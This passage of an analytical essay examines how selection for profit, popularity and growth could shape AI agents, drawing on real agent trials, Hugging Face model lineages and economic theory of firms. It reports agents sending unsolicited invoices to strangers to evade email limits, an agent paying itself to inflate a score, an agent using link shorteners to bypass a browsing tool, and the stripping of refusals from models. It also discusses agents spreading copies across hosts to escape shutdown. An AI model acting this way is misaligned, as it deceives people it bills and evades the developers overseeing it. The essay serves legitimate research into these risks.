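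Two of the agents billed strangers. The agent on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered paid checks of people's public code and sent out free reports as samples. When its email provider limited it, it bought a subscription to another, which soon blocked it. It then sent 50 people unsolicited invoices totaling $12,350 through Stripe, because Stripe emails invoices itself. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that it was "a legitimate sales action". The agent on Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from the forum Hacker News and repeatedly emailed them offers to rewrite their CVs. When it reached its email limit, it also switched to invoices, totaling $81. Bottleneck Labs halted both agents and voided every invoice.

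The agents showed the same kind of persistence as Claude did when it used link-shortening services to get around its browsing tool. They seem to have treated a limit on spam as a delivery problem. As in the simulated vending business, the prompt set no limits, so the emails are not evidence that any agent wanted money for itself.

Grok also paid itself $5, which Bottleneck Labs did not count as revenue. In a contest scored automatically by payments received, that $5 would have put Grok first.

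Almost every agent spent most of its time idle, having set its software to wait. One stayed idle for more than 40 hours in a row. This can't have been to save money, because the agents didn't pay for their model use out of their $300.

### Fifteen businesses and no profit

The most careful of these trials so far is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which had its first results in December 2026. Three models each came up with and started five businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a website and the ability to take payments. Agents could advertise but not contact strangers uninvited. They had to give refunds readily, deliver within 24 hours and sell something customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

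| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, asked for human help 21 times and wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. It read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned customers away. Andon Labs said Astra had worked out that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. But according to 新智元's Chinese news item *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), it reached this conclusion more from pessimism than from data.

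Fable sold mostly funeral programmes and energy reports for builders. It refused to enter a false date of birth on a form, while Neon twice made one up. Neon also promised customers things it didn't have yet, but it needed less help and completed tasks that the other models passed to a person.

The ranking may partly reflect luck, since each model had only five businesses and one of Astra's lost more than four of Fable's did. If the two models were equally good, their results would differ at least this much by chance about one time in ten. The businesses also had little more than three days, just before Christmas, to find customers, which put any idea that needs time to catch on at a disadvantage. The losses would be larger if they included the cost of model use, which Andon hasn't published. In the Bottleneck trial, model use cost nearly eight times as much as everything the agents bought.

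### What profit rewards before and after break-even

Suppose that an agent spends s dollars and gets back m dollars in revenue for each dollar spent. Its profit is

(m − 1) × s

If m, the revenue from each dollar spent, is below 1, the best choice is to spend nothing. Adding Fable's revenue to its losses implies that it spent about $342 per business and got back 41 cents per dollar. An agent that kept its $1,000 and spent nothing would have done better than all 15 businesses.

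Selecting on profit at this stage therefore favours inactivity. It may also favour restraint, since Astra's caution about terms of service and its requests for help accompanied its small losses. But profit favours these traits only at agents' current level of performance. A developer who picked Astra for its profit would get an agent that gave up on selling, which is useful only if there was no money to be made. That agent might also give up too soon on other jobs.

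Once m passes 1, the formula implies the opposite, because the most profitable agent is then the one that spends most. Fable may be close to that point. It turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, while businesses run by people typically manage about 4%. At the human rate, and with nothing else changed, Fable would have got back about 96 cents per dollar. With a return of $1.20 per dollar, it would have made $68 per business, and Astra's caution would have been an expensive mistake instead of the winning strategy. Andon Labs concludes that the best models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. The task looks easier in its simulated vending business, where the leading models finish the year with a profit, than it does with real customers.

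A rule that ends an agent when its money runs out has similar effects. For example, two agents might start with $100 each. One does almost nothing and pays $2 a day for hosting, so it lasts 50 days. The other works hard, spends $20 a day and earns $10, so it lasts 10 days. The busy agent has to earn more than $18 a day to outlast the idle one, and at least $20 to survive indefinitely. This kind of selection consistently rewards earning only above that point, where an agent can also reinvest its surplus, as firms do.

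Misconduct would also matter more if agents could break even. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for steady revenue may find that illegal or borderline work pays better, even if its developer built it for something harmless. They expect good safety training to reduce this drift but not eliminate it. In the Bottleneck trial, two agents tried such methods within three days, without any selection over generations. The methods earned nothing, so selecting agents for profit would not have favored them.

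The outcome could easily have been different. The Qwen agent's 50 invoices averaged $247, and the average agent in the trial cost about $450, including model use. If just one recipient in 25 had paid without checking the bill, two typical payments would have been enough to make an agent with average costs profitable. Staff prevented this by voiding the invoices, and banks and payment companies would probably have caught the agent before long. Selection on profit will favour honest agents only where someone reliably stops dishonest ones from getting paid.

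Training an agent to make a profit might be harmless at first. Claudius could have made more money just by not selling metal cubes at a loss. The risk would come later, once the agent had learned all it could from selling honestly and the main way left to improve its score was to cheat.

### Who owns the money, and who can stop the agent

The motto on Andon Market's website is signed "Luna, Owner", and the shop calls itself the first AI-owned boutique in San Francisco. Legally, an AI can't own a shop. Qu and colleagues explain that legal systems don't recognise AI software as an independent actor and generally hold its developers or operators responsible. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the developers of a chatbot. Money in an account that a sponsor opened therefore belongs to the sponsor, whatever the agent is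 called.

Andon takes the same approach to its staff. Fortune (2026) reports that the people who work in Luna's shop are employees of Andon Labs with guaranteed pay. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that when a worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna issued warnings and recommended dismissal, but people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

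When an agent generates its own key, the person who owns its money may not control that money. The creator of an automaton probably owns its money in law but can't spend it without the key, and a thief who copies the key can spend it. If the creator loses interest, the agent may keep running with no one who feels responsible for it. Qu and colleagues consider giving such agents a limited legal status, like that of a company, so that courts could fine them or require them to carry insurance. They worry that people would use full legal status to avoid liability, and prefer powers to freeze an agent's funds while its makers and beneficiaries stay liable.

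Freezing funds is harder with a wallet than with a bank account, because nobody can disable the wallet itself. But automatons pay for their servers with stablecoins, cryptocurrencies meant to keep a steady value, and the companies that issue stablecoins can usually freeze the coins in a wallet. Automatons also run on Conway Research's own cloud service, so the company could presumably switch off an automaton and all of its descendants there, no matter how much they had earned. In practice, this puts automatons at Level 2 at most.

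An agent that spread its copies over several hosts would escape this. Qu and colleagues think that some people will build such agents, as experiments or because an agent that doesn't depend on one platform is harder to shut out of a market. They expect the early versions to share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer part of their surplus, since most developers will want the profits. A developer who shared the wallet could still stop the copies from spreading by withdrawing the money.

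## Popular community versions of open-weight models

People copy and alter open-weight models all the time, while agents that copy themselves to new servers are still mostly an idea. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted more than 2.6 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in February 2026. Anyone can download a model there, change it and publish the result, and popularity partly determines which versions others find and build on. It is fairly clear from the records which versions people make, but much less clear why some succeed.

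### How a released model gets descendants

A fine-tune is a model trained further on new data, such as medical questions. A merge combines the parameters of two or more models, often by averaging them, and needs no training. A compressed copy stores each parameter less precisely so the model fits on a laptop. All three derive their parameters from at least one existing model.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 21% of downloads went to fine-tuned models, and only 7% to models that had been through two or more rounds of changes.

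Hugging Face lets users sort models by downloads or likes, so popular models are easier to find and can become even more popular. The two rankings often differ. In a June 2026 listing, the large model DeepSeek-R1 had ten times as many likes as the tiny Qwen3-0.6B but a quarter as many downloads.

### Family trees of two million models

For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. A fine-tune's record can include a tag that names its parent model, and the researchers used these tags to build family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and only two of those, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own.

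The researchers then measured how similar related models were by comparing the words in their records, which cover traits such as licence, language and task. Members of a family were much more alike than random pairs, but two fine-tunes of the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern. If two fine-tunes each changed two traits at random, each would differ from the parent in two traits and from its sibling in as many as four. Siblings can be closer to each other than to the parent only if their makers tend to make the same changes.

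These were the main trends:

| Trait | Typical change from parent to fine-tune |
|---|---|
| Licence | Changes in 15% of cases, usually from a restrictive licence to a more permissive one |
| Languages | Fewer, with a drift towards English |
| Documentation | About half as long, and more often written by software |
| Task | Changes in 23% of cases, mostly in a consistent order, such as from translation to text generation |

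Some of the new licences may even break the terms of the parent's licence.

These trends belong to the transmission term of the Price equation, not the selection term, so they don't show that a version with a permissive licence leaves more descendants. Transmission and selection may even act in opposite directions on documentation length. Fine-tunes have shorter documentation than their parents, but *Learning From the Best* found that popular models tend to have longer documentation and more code examples. Long documentation may not cause the popularity, since well-known companies have more resources to write it.

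Laufer and colleagues compared descriptions of models, not their parameters or behaviour. Training software generates many of these descriptions automatically, which probably makes models derived from the same parent look more alike than they are. The study is good evidence that community developers change models in consistent ways, but it can't show whether persistence or a tendency to seek extra access is among the traits that change.

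### The families that people build on

Alibaba's Qwen, the family that ROME came from, is now the most common base for new community versions. Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and similar adaptations rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

Counts of derivative models vary by source. Hugging Face reported 151,448 derivatives for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models in its summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen, according to Fortune (2026). Lambert and Brand exclude compressed copies for personal computers and anything with five or fewer downloads.

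Downloads are concentrated in a small share of repositories. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that 1.5% of repositories receive 99.2% of downloads, and that no model released in 2026 had reached the top 25 by August. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that about 200 models receive nearly half of all downloads.

This concentration gives a few companies' choices great influence. If a Qwen model tended to take more access than it needed, most new fine-tunes could inherit that tendency. Community developers who chose Qwen for its range of sizes would then be spreading the tendency without having selected for it.

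### What a download counts

Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers therefore adds one to the count, while an automated software test that fetches a small model 50 times a day adds more than 18,000 in a year. This method favours small models, and The AI Wire reports that those with under a billion parameters have received 83% of all downloads.

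Lambert and Brand think that downloads still follow the same broad trends as use, and this seems right for the shift from American to Chinese models. Downloads follow use less closely for individual model families. Llama had the second-most downloads in March 2026, with 476 million, but by August 2025 it had already dropped out of the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. DeepSeek had far fewer downloads than Llama but handled 31% of the text in OpenRouter's data for January 2026.

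AI agents also download models. Hugging Face now publishes data on coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, that search the site for models. If agents choose by download count, they will make popular models more popular.

### Whether popularity finds the best versions

*Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) tested whether users converge on the best models. It evaluated more than 2,000 models from four families on questions about maths, coding and general knowledge. In every family, it found a little-used version that beat the popular ones. One obscure fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B got 96.0% on a maths test, compared with 83.2% for the best popular version.

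Some of the smaller gains could be luck. The researchers picked the best of roughly 500 models per family, using 2,500 questions. If all 500 were equally good, the top scorer would still score nearly three points above the average by chance. The overall gains of 0.8 and 1.6 points in the two Qwen families are within that range, but a 14-point gain in the Mistral family is not.

More than 90% of these hidden gems had no documentation of what they were good at, so users had little chance of finding them. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) likewise advises against choosing a model by downloads or likes alone. Popularity on Hugging Face therefore seems to select only weakly for ability, and would probably select even more weakly for a trait that is harder to observe, such as an agent's restraint.

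### Versions that refuse less

A model's willingness to comply is much easier to advertise. Companies usually train their open-weight models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Other people remove the refusals and publish the modified models as "uncensored".

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) identified 3,471 uncensored versions published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, which keep a version available even if Hugging Face removes the original. The counts are approximate because a language model classified the repositories and the team didn't check its accuracy against human judgements.

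The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after an automated tool appeared in late 2025. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that by May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 versions made with one removal method, up from about 600 in 2024. This growth may have happened mainly because removal became easier, not because more people wanted the results.

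Downloads are better evidence of demand, and they were fairly modest. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories of uncensored models, with a total of 43.1 million downloads by September 2025. One ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. By Lambert and Brand's count, the official Qwen and Llama models together had about 650 million that month, 15 times as many as all the uncensored versions. The 43.1 million may be too high, since the search terms included "roleplay", which doesn't always mean that a model's refusals have been removed.

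In Sokhansanj's tests with 50 unsafe prompts, 20 modified models complied 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

This shows a lasting demand for compliant models, but not that compliance makes a version more popular. Researchers would have to compare uncensored versions with other fine-tunes of the same parent model to show that. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies per uncensored original but gives no comparable figure for ordinary fine-tunes.

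Convenience seems to matter a lot when developers choose a model. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and 30% of them relied on a single family, mainly because Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers, made that family easy to install. The number of new applications also began to rise in mid-2025, months before the surge in new uncensored versions.

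Compliance also doesn't build up much from one model generation to the next. People usually start from a company's official model, so when Alibaba or Google releases a new one that still refuses some requests, someone has to remove the refusals again.

### Obedience is not an aim

A version that refuses less is more obedient to its user, but that doesn't mean it has aims of its own. When a model refuses, it follows its developer's limits against the user's wishes, and an uncensored version does this less often. If such an agent had $400 of cloud credit left over, it would presumably return the money or hide it, whichever its user asked for.

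The danger comes mainly from what users ask for. 10a Labs classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious, including tools for fraud and hacking. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told NPR that some uncensored models cheerfully encourage users who plan to build a bomb. This alarming behavior looks like a more extreme form of GPT-4o's flattery rather than evidence that the model has harmful goals of its own.

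Removing refusals might also weaken other kinds of restraint, such as an agent's reluctance to get around a locked page. Sokhansanj's prompts can't settle this because they only test how models answer direct requests. Running Gray Swan's agent scenarios on several models and their uncensored versions would be a better test.

### Merged models on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Some community developers competed for benchmark scores instead. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face started in 2023 and has since archived, evaluated more than 11,000 models. Unlike Arena, which uses visitors' votes, it ranked models by automatic tests.

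Merged models did very well on the leaderboard. In *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models*, a discussion on the site, one developer complained that people put a lot of effort into fine-tuning a model, only for someone else to merge it with others and take a top spot. Another user replied that merging good models with different blind spots produces a better one.

Both could be right, because merging is useful and takes little computation. Twenty good fine-tunes can be paired in 190 ways, and merging a pair requires no training. A developer who submits the best of the 190 benefits from luck, as companies did with private variants on Arena. If the merges are equally good and the test's random error is half a point, the winner will score about 1.4 points too high. If one parent was trained on the test questions, its merges would probably inherit that advantage.

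Hugging Face later switched to benchmarks meant to be more difficult and harder to game, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. The leaderboard's data also list merges as a separate type, so users can distinguish them from other models.

The leaderboard clearly rewarded merging, but its effect on later models was probably limited. Laufer and colleagues found that merges were much rarer on Hugging Face than other kinds of descendant. Most users download official releases instead. The leaderboard's tests were mainly questions and short tasks without tools, so a high rank gave little indication of how an agent would behave over a long job.

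### Fine-tunes for tools and long tasks

Models built for agent work can be popular. *Release Report* (2026) lists Ornith-1.0-35B, a coding agent trained with reinforcement learning, with 1.14 million downloads less than a month after its release in June 2026. Tencent also promotes its Hy3 model for agent work, but Hy3 had only about 11,800 downloads after two weeks. Something other than advertised agent skills must explain most of that difference. Size is an obvious candidate, because Hy3 has 299 billion parameters and few people own a computer that can run it.

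There is also some evidence that people connect open-weight models to tools. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a search that found 175,000 publicly reachable computers running open models, nearly half of them set up to let the model use tools. However, these computers overwhelmingly ran the same few models. Their owners seem to have used a standard release that supported tools, without looking for a community version that was especially good at using them. People who leave such a computer open to the internet also may not be typical users.

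Total downloads would be a poor measure of whether users prefer persistent models, because most downloads are of models too small for long tasks. A fairer comparison would use fine-tunes that share a parent model, size and release month but differ in whether they had extra training in tool use. If the fine-tunes with that training had more downloads and more models derived from them, users and developers would be favouring tool use.

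Researchers would have to test models' behaviour to find out whether popularity also favours overreach. This is easier with open-weight models than with ROME because many old versions are still on Hugging Face, while outsiders can't examine ROME's early checkpoints. Researchers could give parent models and their fine-tunes the same jobs, including some with a locked page or an unused budget, and check whether the versions with the most descendants take more access or resources than the job needs.

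## Business firms and selection for growth

A popular community model spreads when people copy it, but a business firm can grow by reinvesting some of its profit. Economists have argued since 1950 about which firms this kind of growth favours, and whether the survivors must be trying to maximise profit. Several of their models suggest that competition favours those who accumulate wealth, whatever they want it for.

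### Profit without a profit motive

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms with profits survive and firms with losses disappear, whatever their managers were thinking. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, not earn the highest possible profit, so if they are all lazy, a slightly less lazy firm will do well. He also doubted that anyone could deliberately maximise profit, because each decision has many possible outcomes. If one plan has a higher average return and another has a smaller risk of ruin, neither is simply "the maximum".

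Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the cars on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit their drivers with foresight. If the petrol moves to another road, the pattern of traffic changes although no driver has changed course. Similarly, a rise in wages can shift an industry towards firms that employ fewer people, even if every manager truthfully says that wages did not affect hiring.

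Long survival is also weak evidence of skill. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century may have been lucky in the same way, and nobody can tell without knowing how many firms started.

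Alchian thought that real managers copy rules that seem to work for successful firms, such as a standard markup on costs, rather than acting at random. They sometimes improve a rule by accident when they copy it imperfectly. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection.

In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that firms prosper and expand when their behaviour happens to match what a profit maximiser would do, and otherwise lose resources (described in Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). On this view, economists can assume that firms maximise profit even if managers act from habit. This claim is stronger than Alchian's because selection can favour maximisers only if the market contains some.

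Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that a firm with market power can sometimes outlast profit-maximising firms by giving up some of its own profit to reduce theirs by more. The vending agents that tried to control a rival's supplies had a similar opportunity.

### What a firm passes on, and how fast

The economist Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that comparisons with evolution leave out people's motives. According to Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, she thought that firms tend to grow because businesspeople seek profit, and that no theory of the firm should omit this. She also disliked the suggestion that corporate growth is natural and inevitable, and cited the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller's claim that "the growth of a large business is merely a survival of the fittest". The growth of Rockefeller's company, Standard Oil,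 was not inevitable, since the US Supreme Court had ordered its break-up in 1911.

Alchian had allowed for motives, so Penrose's objection doesn't refute him. But motives matter when conditions change. A firm that makes money only through a fixed habit will keep the habit after it stops being profitable, while a firm whose managers want profit will look for another way to make money.

Sidney Winter asked in 1964 what would have to be true for selection to favour profit maximisers. One requirement is that a firm's behaviour must persist. If a firm chooses the best price by chance this year and picks another at random next year, its growth won't spread the good decision. Richard Nelson and Winter later answered that firms have routines, established ways of doing things that continue as staff come and go. Their 1982 book, as Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) describe it, applied variation, replication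 and selection to firms. In Nelson and Winter's model, profit maximisers reinvest their earnings, grow fastest and eventually dominate. But the model holds prices fixed and gives every firm the same technology, and Nelson and Winter recognised that the most profitable routine might change with market conditions.

Selection among firms may also be too slow to matter. Suppose that efficient firms start with a tenth of the market and grow by 6% a year, while the rest grow by 5%. The efficient firms will need about 230 years to reach half the market, and their industry will probably be very different by then. If the efficient firms grow by 10% a year instead, they will need about 47 years.

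### Why a profit maximiser eventually fails

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Friedman's. In their model, a firm that maximises profit is certain to fail eventually, while some firms with other aims may survive forever.

The result depends on how profit is defined. Here it means the money that a firm pays out to its owners, with later payments counting for less. Each firm has a reserve of capital. Its earnings vary randomly, and it goes bankrupt if the reserve reaches zero. A larger reserve protects the firm, but it also makes impatient owners wait for their money. A firm therefore maximises profit by letting its reserve grow to a certain cap and paying out everything above it. A run of losses will eventually use up the capped reserve and bankrupt the firm.

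In the simplest version of the model, a firm that starts at its cap b survives for an average of

(s / 2m²) × (e^(2mb/s) − 1) − b/m

years, where m is its average yearly earnings and s is their variance. Take a firm that earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, and owners who discount future payments at 10% a year. Its best cap is about $5.7 million, and it will last about 27 years on average.

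Another firm has the same earnings and starting reserve but pays out a fixed $800,000 a year and keeps the rest. It has about a 44% chance of never failing, because its reserve can grow without limit. Its payouts are worth about $6.4 million to the owners today, compared with $10 million for the capped firm. The $6.4 million is still more than the $5.7 million in the reserve, so investors might fund the firm if they had no better offer.

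In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm that hoards can still raise money if it is very productive, because it can pay investors the going rate without paying them everything it could. If new hoarders and new profit maximisers enter every year, the number of hoarders that never fail keeps growing while the number of profit maximisers levels off, so eventually almost none of the surviving firms are profit maximisers.

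The argument requires that returns to capital eventually fall as a firm grows, and that a firm that runs out of money cannot refinance itself cheaply forever. If starting a firm involves sunk costs, it also requires that investors cannot copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. Otherwise they would fund only copies that maximised profit. Dutta and Radner consider these conditions realistic, and they are realistic for ordinary firms.

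However, "eventually" can mean a very long time. If the owners in the example discounted at 5% instead of 10%, the best cap would be about $8.4 million and the capped firm would last about 121 years on average. The theorem is therefore a good reason to doubt that surviving firms must be profit maximisers, though it is little help in predicting which firms will exist in 2050.

### Wealth flows to savers and good forecasters

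Investors compete as well as firms. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, survey models in which investors trade claims that pay out if a particular event happens. In the simplest version, each investor puts a fraction β of their wealth back into the market every period, spends the rest, and divides the investment according to how likely they think each event is. Their long-run fate depends on a survival index:

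survival index = log β − forecast error

The forecast error is a standard measure of how far the investor's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero if they match. If an investor's index is below the highest in the market, their share of total wealth shrinks towards zero.

If two investors forecast equally well, only their saving rates determine whose wealth grows faster. Suppose both start with $100 and earn 10% a period on whatever they reinvest. One reinvests 95% of their wealth each period and the other 90%.

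| Periods | Investor who reinvests 95% | Investor who reinvests 90% | Bigger saver's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | 50% |
| 10 | $155 | $90 | 63% |
| 25 | $301 | $78 | 79% |
| 50 | $903 | $61 | 94% |
| 100 | $8,159 | $37 | 99.6% |

The 10% return doesn't affect the shares, because both investors earn it. After 50 periods, the ratio between them is

(0.95 / 0.90)^50 ≈ 14.9

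so a difference of five percentage points in saving is enough to give one investor nearly everything. It takes much longer if savers are rare. An investor who reinvests 95% but starts with only 1% of the total has about 13% after 50 periods and needs about 85 periods to reach half.

Saving can also make up for bad judgement. Suppose the two investors bet on a fair coin. The one who reinvests 90% knows the coin is fair, while the one who reinvests 95% thinks it comes up heads 65% of the time. The bigger saver still ends up with almost all the money.

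This arithmetic does not depend on why someone saves. A miser, a parent with large plans for their children and a charity raising money for a hospital will have the same fortune if they earn the same return and reinvest the same fraction. Selection still favours any motive that leads to postponed spending, since people who want to spend their money now will drop out. An open-ended aim does this as well as love of money. AI agents that kept and reinvested their earnings could therefore succeed whether they sought resources as a means to another goal or as a goal in itself.

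The survival index applies when people can trade claims on every relevant event. When they can't, over-optimistic investors may bid up the price of an asset so far that accurate forecasters choose to spend more and save less, and so lose their share of the market. Selection among firms can also go wrong because prices change as capital moves. In Blume and Easley's 2002 model, inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

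### Managers who expand a firm at its owners' expense

Managers sometimes expand a company further than its owners would like. William Baumol suggested in 1959 that large firms often try to maximise sales, as long as profit stays high enough to satisfy shareholders. Suppose a firm could make $10 million profit on sales of $100 million, or $8 million on sales of $130 million. If shareholders will accept $8 million, a manager who maximises sales will choose the second option.

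Michael Jensen's 1986 theory of free cash flow explains where the money for such growth comes from. Free cash flow is what remains after a firm has funded every project that should earn more than the cost of its capital. Paying this money out would benefit the owners but leave managers with less under their control. Jensen's main example was the American oil industry after the price rises of the 1970s, when companies kept spending heavily on exploration with poor returns and bought unrelated businesses. Mobil, for instance, bought the owner of the department store chain Montgomery Ward.

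Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz found in 2005 that shareholders of American companies making acquisitions between 1998 and 2001 lost about $240 billion around the announcements, or 12 cents for every dollar spent. But a few very large deals caused the overall loss, and without them the shareholders would have gained. A fall in the buyer's share price also doesn't necessarily mean the deal was bad, since the announcement may persuade investors that the buyer's shares were already overpriced.

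These cases show that managers often have reasons to make a firm larger than its owners want, but they are weaker evidence that managers want growth for its own sake. Larger firms generally pay their chief executives more, which gives even executives who don't care about running a large firm a reason to expand. Some buyers also overestimate what a deal is worth. Firms may promote unusually ambitious people too, but both explanations could hold even if they don't.

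### Payouts, takeovers and antitrust law

Dividends directly weaken the advantage of accumulation. If the investor who reinvested 95% had to pay out so much each period that only 90% was left to reinvest, the two investors would stay equal. Jensen thought debt worked even better than dividends, because a board can cut a dividend, but lenders can take a company to court if it stops paying interest.

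Takeovers threaten managers who hoard or waste money, because a buyer can replace them and pay out the cash. Dutta and Radner point out that the strength of this threat depends on the cost of a takeover, which includes buying a large block of shares and losing the existing managers' knowledge. If the cost is very high, the threat has no effect, and if it is moderate, managers will hoard less but may not stop. Takeovers are also an unreliable check on empire-building because the bidder may be an empire-builder.

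Regulators can use antitrust law to limit a firm's growth without knowing why it wants to grow. American law, for example, prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition, whether the buyer wants power, profit or a better product. Antitrust law does much less to stop a firm that grows by winning customers fairly, and it depends on regulators noticing a problem and being able to win in court.

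### Corporations compared with misaligned AI

Some writers think that corporations already show what a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with people's interests, would be like. In a 2017 talk, the novelist Charles Stross called corporations very old, very slow AIs. The same year, the writer Ted Chiang discussed a thought experiment in which an AI told to pick strawberries covers the world in strawberry fields. He argued that it really describes technology companies, which single-mindedly pursue growth without asking whether they should. Hendrycks also uses competition between corporations in his argument about selfish AI.

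In a 2018 reply to Chiang, the blogger Scott Alexander objected that a resemblance to capitalism is no reason to think the danger from AI is imaginary. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, argued that corporations are a poor guide to very capable AI because people do the thinking in them. A company can choose the best idea any employee has, but it can't easily produce an idea that none of them could think of, and adding employees doesn't make anyone think faster.

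A corporation can keep growing even if nobody in it values growth for itself, because pay, habit and fear of competitors all encourage growth. Its behaviour is therefore poor evidence of a single underlying desire, and the same may be true of an AI agent. But corporations differ from AI systems in at least three ways that affect selection.

A profitable firm reinvests some of its earnings to grow. A language model that tops a benchmark or attracts customers has no earnings to reinvest, because the revenue goes to its developer. The reinvestment argument therefore applies to AI companies and to agents with their own wallets, such as automatons, but not to a model that a developer picks by its test score.

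AI systems can also be copied much more exactly than firms. Firms imitate each other from the outside and often make mistakes, while a developer can copy a checkpoint perfectly and build on it within weeks. This removes most of Winter's difficulty about inheritance, and it could make selection take far less time than the 230 years in the example of the efficient firms. It also brings a business run by a copyable agent closer to the exception in Dutta and Radner's theorem, in which investors can insist on the version that pays them the most.

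A corporation consists of people with other loyalties. Employees can refuse an order, resign or go to the press, and a court can make executives testify and hand over their emails. An AI agent has no staff who might object to its plans, although its developer can read its logs and switch it off.

An agent with its own wallet has no shareholders asking for dividends, but its developer could impose the equivalent by regularly withdrawing everything above a fixed balance. If Dutta and Radner's reasoning carries over, an agent with a capped balance will eventually run out of money, and the developer will then have to decide whether to fund it again.

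## Promotion contests and ambitious people

Firms also select among their own employees when they promote one person over others. Many people suspect that this fills the top posts with those who most want power. That could happen because people who want power get better results, or because they are more likely to seek promotion. The evidence for the second explanation is stronger, which weakens the comparison with AI, since a language model doesn't apply for anything.

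### Why the best result often comes from a gamble

*Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) models a contest to become chief executive. Managers choose projects, and the board promotes whoever seems most able based on the results. Overconfident managers underestimate risk, so they take on riskier projects, some of which destroy value. They are still more likely than rational managers to get the top job, because the best result often comes from a risky project that succeeded.

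Suppose that ten managers are equally skilled and the one with the best result wins promotion. Nine of them choose ordinary projects, whose results follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The tenth chooses projects with the same average but a standard deviation of 2. A result of x beats all nine cautious managers with probability

Φ(x)^9

where Φ(x) is the chance that one cautious manager scores below x. Averaged over the tenth manager's possible results, this gives a 24% chance of promotion, compared with about 8.5% for each of the others. The tenth manager is just as likely to come last, but a contest that rewards only the winner ignores that.

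The effect builds up over a career. Risk-takers start as 10% of the staff and are no better at the job than their colleagues. If the winners of many such contests compete again in random groups of ten, and nobody changes their habits, risk-takers will win about 46% of the second promotions and 72% of the third.

Real boards can consider more than who has the top score. In Goel and Thakor's model, the board tries to maximise the firm's value. Some overconfidence helps because it offsets a chief executive's natural caution, but too much does harm, partly because overconfident chief executives spend too little on gathering information. The board fires chief executives who are extremely overconfident or extremely timid.

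In the ten-manager contest, the tenth manager may gamble because they misjudge the risk, or because they want the job so badly that they accept a higher chance of coming last. The odds are the same either way, so the winner of such a contest may be ambitious, or may have poor judgement and no interest in power.

### Good salespeople who became worse managers

The Peter Principle, from a satirical 1969 book, is the idea that employees rise until they reach a job they can't do. Benson, Li and Shue (2019) tested a version of it in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, with records from 131 American firms that used the same sales software. The records run from 2005 to 2011 and cover 38,843 sales workers, 1,553 of whom became managers.

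Sales strongly predicted promotion. An average worker had a 0.23% chance of promotion each month, and doubling a worker's sales raised that chance by about a third. Over a year, the chance rose from roughly 2.7% to 3.6%. Being the top seller in a team added another 0.66 percentage points a month.

Benson and colleagues measured how good the new managers were by comparing what the same workers sold under different managers. If one manager had sold twice as much as another before promotion, subordinates each sold 6.1% less under that manager. This estimate is rather uncertain, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a fall of about 12%.

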